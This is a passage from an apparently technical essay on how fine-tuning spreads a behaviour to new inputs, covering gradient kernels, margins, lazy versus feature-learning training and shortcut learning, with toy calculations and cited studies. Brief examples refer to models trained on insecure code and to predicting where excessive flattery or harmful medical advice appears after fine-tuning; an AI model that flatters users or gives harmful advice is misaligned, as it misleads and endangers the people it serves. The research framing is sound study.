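To see why, take a training prompt *x* and a new prompt *x*′. For each prompt, list how much the logit margin would change with each parameter. The kernel *K*(*x*, *x*′) is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. A small training step on *x* changes the margin on *x* by about *c*·*K*(*x*, *x*) and the margin on *x*′ by about *c*·*K*(*x*, *x*′), where *c* depends on the learning rate and the loss. Dividing the second change by the first gives

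relative breadth = *K*(*x*, *x*′) / *K*(*x*, *x*)

In the toy network with margins of *w* − 4 and *w*/2 − 4, each list has one entry, 1 for *x* and 1/2 for *x*′. So *K*(*x*, *x*) = 1 and *K*(*x*, *x*′) = 1/2, and their ratio is 0.5, the same relative breadth as before. If "near" just means that this ratio is high, no experiment with small training steps could show that behaviour fails to spread to near cases.

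Shepard's law has a milder version of the problem, because he derived his distances from the same kind of behaviour that they describe. It avoids the full problem in part because the exponential shape and the small number of dimensions could both have turned out wrong.

A claim about the kernel must also be one that a test could prove wrong. An experimenter could calculate the kernel before fine-tuning, use it to rank a few hundred new prompts by how much their outputs should change, and then train the model for thousands of steps. The ranking could be wrong, because the entries in the lists may change as the parameters do. If the ranking were right, the original kernel would have predicted something that its definition did not guarantee.

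A harder test would be to predict how one behaviour spreads from how another does. The experimenter could map the distances between prompts using the spread of harmful medical advice, then use that map to predict where excessive flattery will appear after training on a few examples of flattery. Success would suggest that the distances depend on the model and its prompts rather than on the behaviour, while failure would suggest that each behaviour needs its own map.

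In either test, the kernel or the map should predict better than word overlap and topic labels do on the same prompts. Those two measures are not circular, because they use no information from the network, but distance between inputs can fail to predict spillover. The new prompts should also avoid the wording of the training examples, because otherwise word overlap could explain much of the kernel's or the map's success.

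## Whether larger margins on trained examples widen what is covered

Training often continues after a network gets every training example right, and the logit margins on those examples keep growing. A response with a larger margin sometimes holds under larger changes to the input, but this depends on which kind of margin has grown and which features of the input made it grow.

### Three kinds of margin

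Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, distinguish output, input and hidden margins. The output margin is the logit gap already used to measure strength. For an input *x* with correct output *i* and best rival *j*, whose logits are *z_i*(*x*) and *z_j*(*x*), it is

*m*(*x*) = *z_i*(*x*) − *z_j*(*x*)

The input margin, or distance from *x* to the decision boundary, is the size of the smallest change *δ* that produces a tie:

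min ‖*δ*‖ such that *z_i*(*x* + *δ*) = *z_j*(*x* + *δ*)

For an image, ‖*δ*‖ is usually the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. A hidden margin is the same kind of distance, measured in the activations at some layer instead of in the pixels.

Nobody can feasibly compute these distances exactly in a deep network. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, use an approximation that divides the output margin by its steepness:

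distance ≈ *m*(*x*) / ‖∇*m*(*x*)‖

Here ∇*m*(*x*) lists how quickly the margin changes with each number in the input. If the margin is 6 and falls by 2 per unit of distance in the steepest direction, the boundary is about 3 units from *x*.

The normalized margin corrects for the size of the weights. In a simple layered network without constant "bias" terms, multiplying every weight by *c* multiplies every logit by *c^L*, where *L* is the number of layers. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, therefore define

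normalized margin = (smallest *m*(*x*) in the training set) / ‖*θ*‖^*L*

where ‖*θ*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Making all the weights larger in proportion does not change this number, but changing their relative sizes can.

### Tripling every logit

Suppose someone multiplies every logit of a trained network by three. The table shows the result for three inputs when there are two possible outputs.

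| Input | Margin before | Probability before | Margin after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained case | 2 | 88% | 6 | 99.8% |
| New case A | 0.5 | 62% | 1.5 | 82% |
| New case B | −1 | 27% | −3 | 5% |

Tripling the logits makes the response in the trained case much stronger but does not move the decision boundary, because two equal logits are still equal after tripling. The input margins also stay the same, since the output margin and its steepness have both tripled. With a threshold of 50%, coverage does not change. Strength and breadth are therefore separable in the third sense here, although the intervention is trivial.

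Whether tripling the logits widens coverage depends on the threshold. At 80%, coverage grows to include case A. If the program samples its outputs, tripling the logits makes the trained response more frequent where it was already likely and less frequent elsewhere, as in case B.

Increasing all the logits in proportion does not widen a response's coverage. This is consistent with the threshold model of generalization gradients, where raising the height *a* widened coverage because the threshold *t*, which corresponds to the rival's logit, stayed fixed. Tripling both *a* and *t* would leave the covered radius unchanged. Strengthening a response widens its coverage when its logit also rises relative to its rivals' logits in new cases.

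### Why the margins keep growing

With two outputs, the usual loss on an example with margin *m* is ln(1 + e^(−*m*)). Its slope, which scales the example's effect on the weights, has size 1/(1 + e^*m*). This is 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.0025 at a margin of 6. It never reaches zero, so gradient descent can always lower the loss by making the margins larger.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where this leads for a linear classifier, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. They assumed separable data, meaning that some choice of weights gets every training example right. After *t* steps the weights are

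*w*(*t*) = *ŵ*·log *t* + *ρ*(*t*)

where *ŵ* is the smallest set of weights that gives every example an output margin of at least 1, and *ρ*(*t*) is a remainder that stays bounded for almost all datasets. As *t* increases, the first term dominates, so the direction of the weights approaches that of *ŵ*. In a linear classifier, an example's distance from the boundary is its output margin divided by ‖*w*‖, so *ŵ* is also the direction that puts the nearest training example as far from the boundary as possible. It is the maximum-margin solution. Unlike the tripling of logits, this drift does move the boundary.

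The drift happens because examples with small margins come to dominate training. An example's effect on the weights shrinks roughly as e^(−*m*), where *m* is its margin, so an example with a margin of 5 has about 148 times the effect of one with a margin of 10. Late in training, almost all the adjustment comes from the examples nearest to the boundary.

Training approaches the maximum-margin direction extremely slowly. The remaining distance shrinks roughly as 1/log *t*, where *t* is the number of training steps, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The loss shrinks much faster, as 1/*t*. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this slow convergence explains why further training can improve a classifier whose training loss is already tiny.

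Lyu and Li extended the result to deep networks without bias terms. Once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly, a smoothed version of the normalized margin never decreases. The direction of the weights approaches points that satisfy the first-order conditions for maximizing the margin, but these points may not have the largest possible margin. In a test on handwritten digits, the normalized margin reached about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes over the data at a constant learning rate, and about 0.0012 when they increased the learning rate as the loss fell. They also report that longer training noticeably increased the distance from both training and test images to the decision boundary. Such late growth in the margin is one proposed cause of grokking.

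These results may matter less for fine-tuned language models. Schreiber and Goldstein trained for only 43 steps, which leaves little time for a logarithmic drift. Text is also not separable in general, because the same words can have different continuations in the training data. The optimizer is a further complication. Soudry and colleagues say that adaptive variants such as Adam change gradient descent's bias towards maximum margin, although later proofs show similar biases for Adam.

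### What margins predict about held-out examples

If larger margins help with new inputs, networks with larger margins should make fewer mistakes on images they did not train on. Jiang and colleagues tested this with 756 networks that classified small photographs from two datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The networks differed in width, learning rate and other settings. For each network, they measured approximate distances to the decision boundary at the input and at three hidden layers, corrected them for the scale of the activations, and summarized each layer's distances with five numbers, such as the median. They then fitted a linear formula to predict the gap between training and test accuracy from the logarithms of these 20 numbers.

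The formula accounted for 94%, 87% and 97% of the variation in the gap in three groups of networks, after adjustment for the number of predictors. On networks left out of the fitting, it accounted for 90%, 81% and 96%. A comparable formula based on output-layer margins accounted for 73% in the one group where it was tried.

Margins measured in raw pixels are much less informative about test accuracy. Mouton and colleagues compared the two in a public collection of 550 image classifiers, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation averaged only 0.24 and was negative for two of the eight sets of networks.

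Mouton and colleagues suggest that the nearest boundary often lies in a direction in which real images do not vary. In a standard dataset of handwritten digits, for example, the border pixels are black in every training image. A small change to those pixels might alter a network's answer, but ordinary test digits never contain that change. They therefore allowed movement only along the three to eight directions in which the training images varied most. The average correlation of these constrained margins with test accuracy was 0.66, compared with 0.51 for the better of two hidden-layer measures. They note that constraining the search amounts to choosing a new measure of distance, a choice that also arises with prompts.

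Constrained margins also sometimes predict generalization poorly. On one set of networks, their correlation with generalization was 0.23, below the 0.36 for unconstrained margins. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) finds that large margins have no strong correlation with test performance in many cases.

Correlation also does not show that enlarging the margins would improve test accuracy. Mouton and colleagues mention that Elsayed and colleagues had earlier trained networks to have larger margins. The margins grew measurably, but test accuracy did not improve significantly.

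The test images in all these studies resemble the training images, and Mouton explicitly limits his dissertation to similarly distributed test data. If the training set contains many photographs of frogs, a held-out photograph of a frog is already covered, so accuracy on it measures strength rather than breadth. The studies therefore don't show how larger margins affect behaviour on new kinds of input.

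### One classifier, two features

Suppose a linear classifier distinguishes cows from camels with the score *a*·shape + *b*·background, where a positive score means "cow". Shape is positive for cows and negative for camels, so shape alone predicts the label perfectly. Background is 2 for grass and −2 for sand. In training, 90% of the cows stand on grass and 90% of the camels stand on sand.

Let every cow have a shape of 1. A cow on grass is the point (1, 2), a cow on sand is (1, −2), and the camels are their mirror images. Giving both cows a margin of at least 1 requires *a* + 2*b* ≥ 1 and *a* − 2*b* ≥ 1. The smallest weights that satisfy both are *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so the maximum-margin classifier ignores the background. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) uses a four-point dataset of this kind to show that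 a misleading correlation alone does not make a maximum-margin classifier rely on it.

Gradient descent approaches that solution only gradually. Early in training, all examples affect the weights about equally, so the 90% majority gives the background a positive weight. With a loss of e^(−*m*), the background's contribution to the score settles at about ±1.1, while the contribution of shape grows with the logarithm of training time (steps multiplied by the learning rate). Shape contributes about 6.4 at time 1,000 and 13.3 at time 1,000,000. A sandy background would have to be about 6 times as strong as in training to make the classifier mistake a cow for a camel at the earlier time, and about 12 times as strong at the later time.

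In this case, longer training widens coverage. But the probability of the right answer for a cow on grass rises only from 99.94% to 99.9999%, so a test on familiar pictures would barely show the change.

Suppose the example is the same except that the few cows on sand are all close-ups with an unmistakable shape value of 5, and the camels on grass mirror them. The table compares a classifier that uses shape alone with the maximum-margin classifier, whose weights are now *a* = *b* = 1/3. It gives each cow's distance from the boundary, which is negative if the cow is on the wrong side.

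| Cow | Shape | Background | Distance, shape alone | Distance, maximum margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on grass (trained) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.12 |
| Close-up, on sand (trained) | 5 | −2 | 5 | 2.12 |
| Ordinary, on sand (new) | 1 | −2 | 1 | −0.71 |

Maximizing the margin has more than doubled the smallest distance from a training example to the decision boundary, from 1 to 2.12. The classifier still extends the label "cow" to new cases, but it now labels an ordinary camel on grass as a cow and an ordinary cow on sand as a camel.

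Nagarajan and colleagues call this imbalance geometric skew. They find that classifiers need larger weights to separate more real images by shape, perhaps because larger samples contain harder examples. The cheapest solution can then be to use the background for the majority and reserve shape for the few exceptions. Let *r* be the size of the weights needed to classify the exceptions by shape alone, divided by the size needed to classify everything that way. If the background takes the values 1 and −1, its weight in the maximum-margin solution satisfies

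1 − 2√*r* ≤ background weight ≤ 1/*r* − 1

At *r* = 0.01 the weight is at least 0.8. Flipping the background then lowers a margin by at least 1.6, enough to reverse the answer on an example with a margin of 1. At *r* = 0.8 the weight is at most 0.25.

They also separated this effect from the slow fading of the background's influence. They started with images in which an added feature was aligned with the label half the time and opposed to it the other half, then duplicated the aligned images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates do not change the maximum-margin solution, but neural networks trained on the unbalanced set still depended more on the added feature.

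### A shortcut preferred to a perfect feature

A maximum-margin classifier can rely more on a shortcut than on a feature that predicts the label perfectly, even when that feature is equally clear in every example. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, gave a linear classifier 1,000 examples with 300 numbers each. One number was 1 or −1 and always matched the label. Another, the shortcut, was 10 or −10 and matched the label's sign 90% of the time. The other 298 were random noise.

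Training accuracy reached 100%. On a test set where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing, at less than 40% even after 50,000 passes over the data.

The size of the shortcut explains much of this. A weight of 0.1 on the shortcut gives a margin of 1, whereas the perfect feature needs a weight of 1. The shortcut misclassifies about 100 training examples, but the classifier can use the noise to correct these exceptions. The dot product of an example's noise with itself is about 298, while its dot product with another example's noise is typically about 17 in size. Weights built from the exceptions' noise can therefore correct them with little effect on the other examples. This memorizes the exceptions and does not help with new examples, whose noise is different. Puli and colleagues prove that if the shortcut is large enough, there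 are few enough exceptions and there are enough noise numbers, the maximum-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature.

Networks can also learn to rely on a shortcut that leaves them with smaller margins. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) paired images, placing a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class, and one network reached 95.4% accuracy using the vehicles alone. But the networks trained on the pairs used only the digits. Randomly swapping the vehicles did not affect their answers, while randomly swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) later rigorously defined this bias toward simple features and established it for networks with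 one hidden layer.

A classifier that used both halves would have had a larger margin. If there are *k* independent features, each equal to 1 or −1 and each enough to determine the label, a classifier that uses one feature puts the examples at a distance of 1 from the boundary, while one that weights all the features equally puts them at √*k*. The second classifier would still be right if one of several features became misleading. A larger margin would have meant broader coverage in Shah and colleagues' setting, but it means more reliance on the shortcut in Puli and colleagues' setting, so the size of the margin alone does not show whether breadth will increase or decrease.

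### Making the margins equal

Puli and colleagues propose training for equal margins instead of large ones. In their linear task, a classifier that uses the shortcut has larger margins on examples that follow it than on exceptions, so requiring equal margins prevents the classifier from using the shortcut. They prove that with more training examples than input dimensions, a classifier with the same margin on every training example must use only the perfect feature.

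They tried four loss functions that penalize margins beyond a certain size. One adds a multiple of the squared output to the usual loss. They tested these on celebrity photographs (CelebA), pictures of birds against land or water (Waterbirds) and online comments (CivilComments). The table gives accuracy in the worst-performing group, such as waterbirds on land. They chose the training settings either with or without labels identifying the groups.

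| Dataset | Usual loss, with group labels | Four new losses, with group labels | Usual loss, without | Four new losses, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% | 57.5% | 70.3–76.7% |
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% | 69.1% | 74.5–78.7% |
| CivilComments | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% | 60.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

Limiting the margins improved performance on the worst group in every comparison, which is evidence against the idea that breadth requires ever more strength. However, the figures average only two runs. The worst groups also appear in the training data, though rarely, so the comparisons do not test entirely new kinds of input.

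The proof also depends on how the perfect feature is expressed. In the example with close-up cows, the maximum-margin classifier gives both trained cows the same margin but still fails on the ordinary cow on sand. Shape alone gives unequal margins of 1 and 5. A linear classifier can equalize these only by using the background, whereas a network able to reduce shape to its sign would not need the background. When a network has more parameters than training examples, many solutions can have equal margins, including some that use the shortcut.

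### What a margin guarantees

A large margin does guarantee something about inputs close to a training example. If the output margin is *m* and cannot change by more than *K* per unit of distance, the answer must stay the same everywhere within a radius of

*r* = *m*/*K*

The guaranteed region is a ball centred on the training example. Tripling the logits triples both the margin *m* and the steepness *K*, so the ball stays the same size. Training enlarges it only if the margin grows by a larger factor than the steepness.

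Which inputs the ball contains also depends on how distance is measured. In pixel space, a ball around a picture of a cow contains every small change in brightness, but it may not contain the same picture with the cow moved slightly to the left. For a language model, an experimenter could measure the ball in the space of activations at one layer, but would still have to find out which prompts produce activations inside it.

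The close-up cows show why maximizing the smallest margin can lose coverage. The new case, an ordinary cow on sand, is 4 units from both trained cows. Under the classifier that uses shape alone, the ball around the ordinary cow on grass has a radius of 1, and the ball around the close-up has a radius of 5, which is large enough to contain the new cow. The maximum-margin classifier enlarges the smaller ball by shrinking the larger one, so both have a radius of 2.12 and neither reaches the new cow.

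## Training on fixed features and training that changes them

A large margin guarantees a network's answer only in a small region around each training example. Predicting the output further away requires knowing how each training step changes it there. The gradient kernel *K* measures this change for a single small step. If *K* stays the same throughout training, adding up the changes gives the final output on any new input.

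### When the kernel stays fixed

Let *f*(*x*; *θ*) be the output of interest, such as the logit margin on input *x*, for a network with parameters *θ*. Let ∇*f*(*x*) list how much that output changes with each parameter. While the parameters stay close to their starting values *θ*₀, the output follows a straight line:

*f*(*x*; *θ*) ≈ *f*(*x*; *θ*₀) + ∇*f*(*x*) · (*θ* − *θ*₀)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The approximation is linear in the parameters, but it can still be a complicated function of the input.

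One step of gradient descent changes the parameters by −*η* Σ *s_i* ∇*f*(*x_i*). Here *η* is the learning rate, the sum runs over the training examples *x_i*, and *s_i* is the slope of the loss with respect to the output on *x_i*. Substituting this into the straight-line formula gives the change on a new input *x*′:

change in *f*(*x*′) = −*η* Σ *s_i* ∇*f*(*x*′) · ∇*f*(*x_i*) = −*η* Σ *s_i* *K*(*x*′, *x_i*)

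If *K* does not change between steps, the total change over the whole of training has the same form:

total change in *f*(*x*′) = Σ *c_i* *K*(*x*′, *x_i*)

where *c_i* adds up the pushes from example *x_i*. Each example therefore affects a new input in proportion to the kernel value between them.

In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) gave *K* that name, which is now the usual one. They proved that *K* stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers, if the network starts from suitable random weights. Researchers call training "lazy" when *K* stays almost constant, because training then only reweights features the network already has.

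With a single training example *x*, the sum has one term, so the relative breadth is *K*(*x*′, *x*)/*K*(*x*, *x*) however long training lasts. More training can therefore increase strength and coverage but not relative breadth, just as a generalization gradient can grow taller while keeping the same width.

### Many examples, learned at different speeds

Relative breadth can change in lazy training when there is more than one example. Jacot and colleagues show that, with a squared-error loss, the network independently learns separate components, which are patterns across the training examples. At time *t* (steps multiplied by the learning rate), it has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−*λt*) of a component whose rate is *λ*.

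Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse a request for a bomb recipe (target output 1) but not a question about fireworks (target output 0). Both outputs start at 0. The kernel is 0.55 between each prompt and itself, and 0.45 between the two prompts. One component of the change in outputs raises both together, at a rate of 0.55 + 0.45 = 1. The other raises the output for the bomb request and lowers the output for the fireworks question, at a rate of 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1. Reaching the targets requires equal amounts of each component.

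If a new prompt about the history of gunpowder has a kernel value of 0.5 with each training prompt, only the shared component affects the model's output on it, because the two halves of the contrasting component cancel out.

| Time | Shared component learned | Contrast learned | Bomb request | Fireworks | Gunpowder (new) | Relative breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 10% | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
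| 20 | 100% | 86% | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

The relative breadth, here the gunpowder output divided by the bomb output, falls over time because the model learns the broad component faster. The unwanted refusal of fireworks rises to 0.35 at about time 2.6 and then fades. The kernel never changes, although an observer might conclude from these outputs that the model first formed a crude concept of danger and later refined it.

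Other new prompts can show the opposite trend. For a prompt that responds only to the contrast, with kernel values of 0.05 and −0.05, relative breadth rises from 0.13 at time 1 to 0.46 at time 20.

Broad components may often be the fast ones. Jacot and colleagues calculated the leading components for 512 handwritten digits in a very wide network. The fastest was almost constant, so it moved the output for every digit by about the same amount, and its rate was 42 times that of the next. The size of this gap depends on the network's design, and they report that a higher setting for the bias terms would have made it about ten times larger.

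With a fixed kernel, strength and breadth can also be separable in the third sense, because the developer can change the data. If the model had trained on the bomb request alone until its output reached 0.93, the gunpowder output would have been 0.85. Including the fireworks example reduces the gunpowder output to 0.50 at the same strength.

### When training changes the features

In most networks *K* depends on the parameters, so training changes it. Researchers call this feature learning, or the "rich" regime. Jacot and colleagues saw the kernel "inflate" over 200 training steps in a network with 500 units per layer, but hardly change in one with 10,000. A change in the kernel's shape can alter relative breadth, but inflation alone does not, since multiplying every kernel value by the same factor is equivalent to raising the learning rate.

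A network with three weights can show such a change. It is a small version of the two-layer linear networks that Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues analysed in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022). Each input is a pair of numbers (*x*₁, *x*₂). The first layer computes the feature *p*·*x*₁ + *q*·*x*₂, and the second multiplies it by *v*. Pretraining has set *p* = *q* = 1, and *v* starts at 0. The only training example is the input (1, 0), with a target of 2.

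If training adjusts only *v*, it ends at *v* = 2 and the feature does not change. If training adjusts both layers, *p* grows along with *v*, but *q* stays the same because *x*₂ is zero in the training example. With very small steps, *v*² − *p*² keeps its starting value of −1. Combining this with *v*·*p* = 2 gives *v* = 1.25 and *p* = 1.60.

The table shows the final outputs on the trained input and two new ones. It also includes two variations on training both layers.

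| Training | Trained (1, 0) | New A (0, 1) | New B (1, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only *v* | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Both layers | 2 | 1.25 | 1.38 |
| Both layers, output multiplied by 10 | 2 | 1.96 | 1.02 |
| Both layers, *p* and *q* starting at 0.1 | 2 | 0.14 | 1.93 |

Changing the feature makes the behaviour spread less to A and more to B, because the feature comes to depend more on *x*₁, which B shares with the training example and A does not. In the second row, the kernel of the trained input with itself grows from 1 to 4.1, which only speeds up training. But the kernel ratio falls from 1 to 0.39 for A and rises from 0.5 to 0.81 for B. Relative breadth therefore changes with only one training example, which cannot happen when the kernel is fixed.

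All four rows have the same strength, but the output for A ranges from 0.14 to 2. The three rows with both layers trained use the same data and differ only in the scale of the output or of the starting weights.

### What makes training lazy

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, explain why these scales matter. For a squared-error loss, they show that training is lazy when

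(distance from the starting output to the target) × (curvature) / (steepness)²

is much less than 1. Steepness is how quickly the output changes with the parameters, and curvature is how quickly the steepness itself changes. Multiplying the output by *α* multiplies the curvature by *α* and the squared steepness by *α*². If the output starts at zero, the whole expression shrinks by a factor of *α*. The network can then reach its target before its features have changed much, as in the third row of the table.

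Larger starting weights have a similar effect in many networks, provided that the starting output stays small. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) list wider layers and smaller target values as two other ways to make training lazy in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. They also note that some losses, including the usual loss for classifiers, eventually push a network out of the lazy regime. This fits with how margins grow without limit under the usual classifier loss, since the parameters must keep moving to increase them.

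The learning rate also matters, because a larger step can move the parameters to where the straight-line approximation no longer holds. Chizat and colleagues' criterion doesn't include the learning rate because it assumes very small steps.

In practice these controls are hard to vary one at a time. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, trained small transformers to do modular arithmetic. A larger output scale *α* delayed generalization when they set the learning rate in proportion to 1/*α*², as earlier work had done, but a smaller one delayed it when they kept the learning rate constant. They argue that the 1/*α*² rule suits squared error and plain gradient descent, but not the loss and adaptive optimizer they used. Changing the output scale in such a setting may therefore change the effective step size as well as the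 laziness.

Lazy training often produces worse networks. On CIFAR-10, Chizat and colleagues compared the usual training of two wide image classifiers with lazy training, which they induced by multiplying the output by ten million.

| Network | Training accuracy, usual | Test accuracy, usual | Training accuracy, lazy | Test accuracy, lazy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 99.9% | 89.7% | 61.0% | 61.7% |
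| ResNet | 99.4% | 91.0% | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The lazy networks learned far less, but they did just as well on new images as on the training images, so this result does not show that fixed features make learning narrow.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues give a clearer example of feature learning widening what a network can do. In their task, the correct output is the square of one hidden combination of *D* input numbers. The number of examples needed to generalize grows like *D*² with the initial kernel, but a network that learns features can need only about *D*. In their explanation of grokking, a network that starts out lazy can fit its training data first and generalize later, once its features have adapted.

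### Feature distortion in fine-tuning

In real image classifiers, changing the features can also make a learned behaviour narrower. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues compared two ways of adapting a pretrained network. Linear probing trains only a new final layer on top of fixed features, like training only *v* in the three-weight network. Full fine-tuning trains every layer. The researchers tested both methods on images like the training images and on images from different sources. For example, a network trained to recognize animals from photographs of some breeds or species might be tested on others.

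They also tried linear probing followed by full fine-tuning. The table gives two of their datasets and the averages over all of them.

| Test | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | Probing, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (in-domain) | 97.3% | 91.8% | 97.5% |
| STL (new source, same categories) | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| Living-17 (in-domain) | 97.1% | 96.5% | 97.8% |
| Living-17 (new kinds of each animal) | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
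| Average of 6 in-domain tests | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
| Average of 10 tests on new images | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |

On average, full fine-tuning scored about 2 points higher than linear probing on familiar images and 7 points lower on new ones. It did better on new images in only two of the ten tests, and both used images collected to resemble the training set closely.

The three-weight network illustrates their explanation. The new final layer starts with random or zero weights, so it has to change a lot. While it does, the lower layers adapt to the training images, but their response to other kinds of image changes less. The final layer then fits the altered features and works poorly with the old ones. They call this feature distortion. If linear probing sets the final layer first, fine-tuning has less to correct and changes the features less.

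Measurements on Living-17 support part of this account. Fine-tuning moved the features by an average distance of 0.0188 for familiar images and 0.0167 for new ones. When the final layer was first trained on the fixed features, fine-tuning moved them by 0.0011 and 0.0009, a roughly twentyfold reduction. But ordinary fine-tuning moved the features only about 13% farther for familiar images than for new ones, so it is less clear that uneven movement accounts for the whole loss of accuracy.

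Even when the researchers used the new images to choose the stopping point and learning rate, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% on them, against 67.1% for linear probing. The amount of training therefore does not explain the difference.

The best evidence for separability here is the comparison between full fine-tuning and the two-stage method. On CIFAR-10, their accuracies differ by 0.2 points in-domain and by 8.3 points on STL. Changing the starting weights of one layer therefore changed breadth with almost no change in measured strength, so the third sense of separability holds for these classifiers. But accuracy is the only measure of strength here, and the networks may still have had different margins.

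Feature distortion may be weaker when a developer fine-tunes a chatbot, because the model usually keeps the output layer it learned in pretraining. There is then no randomly initialised layer to cause the large early changes. The rest of the argument still applies, since training examples from one domain can change the features they use and leave others unchanged.

### Which regime language models are in

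Fine-tuning might often be lazy because a pretrained model already has most of what it needs. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested this with RoBERTa-base, a model that fills in missing words. To classify a film review, for instance, they added "It was" and a blank, then compared the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". They also proved that fine-tuning is lazy in the limit of very wide networks if pretraining has already made the network good at the fill-in task.

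They used 14 classification tasks, with 16 or 64 training examples per label and five random samples of each size, and made three checks.

- A classifier built from the initial kernel had to reach at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance.
- The straight-line approximation had to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning.
- The average relative change in the kernel's entries had to be less than 2.

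The kernel classifier passed the first check consistently on 12 tasks, and 8 of these showed lazy behaviour overall. With 16 examples per label, it reached 88.3% on one sentiment task, where fine-tuning reached 89.0%. On a task of sorting questions by type, it reached only 56.0%, compared with 80.3% for fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues suggest that the prompt for that task, which was little more than a colon, gave the model too little information about the task. Adding a suitable prompt also made the kernel match fine-tuning more closely on other tasks.

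These results make lazy fine-tuning plausible, but the thresholds are lenient. Up to half of the improvement could come from changes the straight-line approximation misses, and a kernel whose entries had all doubled would still count as fixed. Malladi and colleagues say they chose the thresholds by hand. The learning rate also mattered. On a news-classification task, the kernel did well, but the best fine-tuning run with an adaptive optimizer used a larger learning rate and was not lazy.

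*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that a large language model's kernel changes during fine-tuning, but its directional structure remains "remarkably stable". On this account, fine-tuning mainly amplifies features that the model already has. If only the kernel's size changes, the model follows the path that the initial kernel predicts, but at a different speed, so its relative breadth at any given strength is the same as in lazy training.

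*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) imposes laziness by penalizing movement away from the pretrained model, which keeps fine-tuning close to the straight-line approximation. It notes that earlier experiments did not always find such behaviour without intervention. Varying the penalty could be a useful experiment on breadth, because it would show how spillover depends on changes to the features.

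*Curvature-Guided LoRA* (Zheng and Proutiere, 2026) uses the approximation without adding evidence for it. The paper assumes the lazy regime and cites earlier studies in support, including that of Malladi and colleagues. It also warns that small changes to a large language model's parameters can have large effects on its loss.

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only small added matrices. Malladi and colleagues prove that if ordinary gradient descent is lazy, LoRA with large enough matrices has almost the same kernel between training examples as full fine-tuning. If the kernel between training examples and new prompts is also almost the same, LoRA should spread a behaviour about as far as full fine-tuning does, so training fewer parameters would not by itself keep the behaviour narrow.

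Malladi and colleagues' experiments don't show whether fine-tuning a model on insecure code is lazy training or feature learning. They cover short classification tasks with few examples, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein trained much larger models to write whole programs. A pretrained model can already write insecure code, which favours lazy training, but thousands of examples and a high learning rate would favour feature learning.

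Performance on the trained task is also a weak test of behaviour on other inputs. In the three-weight network, training only *v* and training both layers give the same output on the trained input, but on input A they give 2 and 1.25. A kernel can therefore match fine-tuning perfectly in covered cases and still overestimate spillover by 60%.

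## How shared features carry a change to other inputs

A training step raises the output on one input by changing how the network weights that input's features. This also changes the output on other inputs that share some of those features. A linear model with two inputs is enough to show how large the change on the other input is and how to prevent it.

### Two overlapping inputs

Let the output be *w*·*x*, where *w* holds two weights that start at zero. The trained input is *u* = (1, 0) and the new input is *v* = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and their overlap, the cosine of the angle between them, is 0.6.

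Training on *u* alone changes only the first weight, because the second number in *u* is zero. Raising the output on *u* by 1 therefore raises the output on *v* by 0.6, and raising it by 3 raises the output on *v* by 1.8. If the behaviour appears at outputs above 1, it appears on *v* once the output on *u* passes 1.67. Added strength therefore extends the behaviour to *v* while relative breadth stays at 0.6.

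A different choice of weights would raise the output on *u* by 1 and leave the output on *v* at zero. The first weight must still be 1, and the second must be −0.75 to cancel the 0.6 that the first adds to the output on *v*. This change has a length of 1.25 instead of 1. In general, the shortest change that raises the output on *u* by 1 and leaves the output on *v* unchanged has length 1/√(1 − overlap²).

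| Overlap of *u* and *v* | Change on *v* if unprotected | Shortest weight change, *v* unprotected | Shortest weight change, *v* held at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 2.29 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 | 7.09 |

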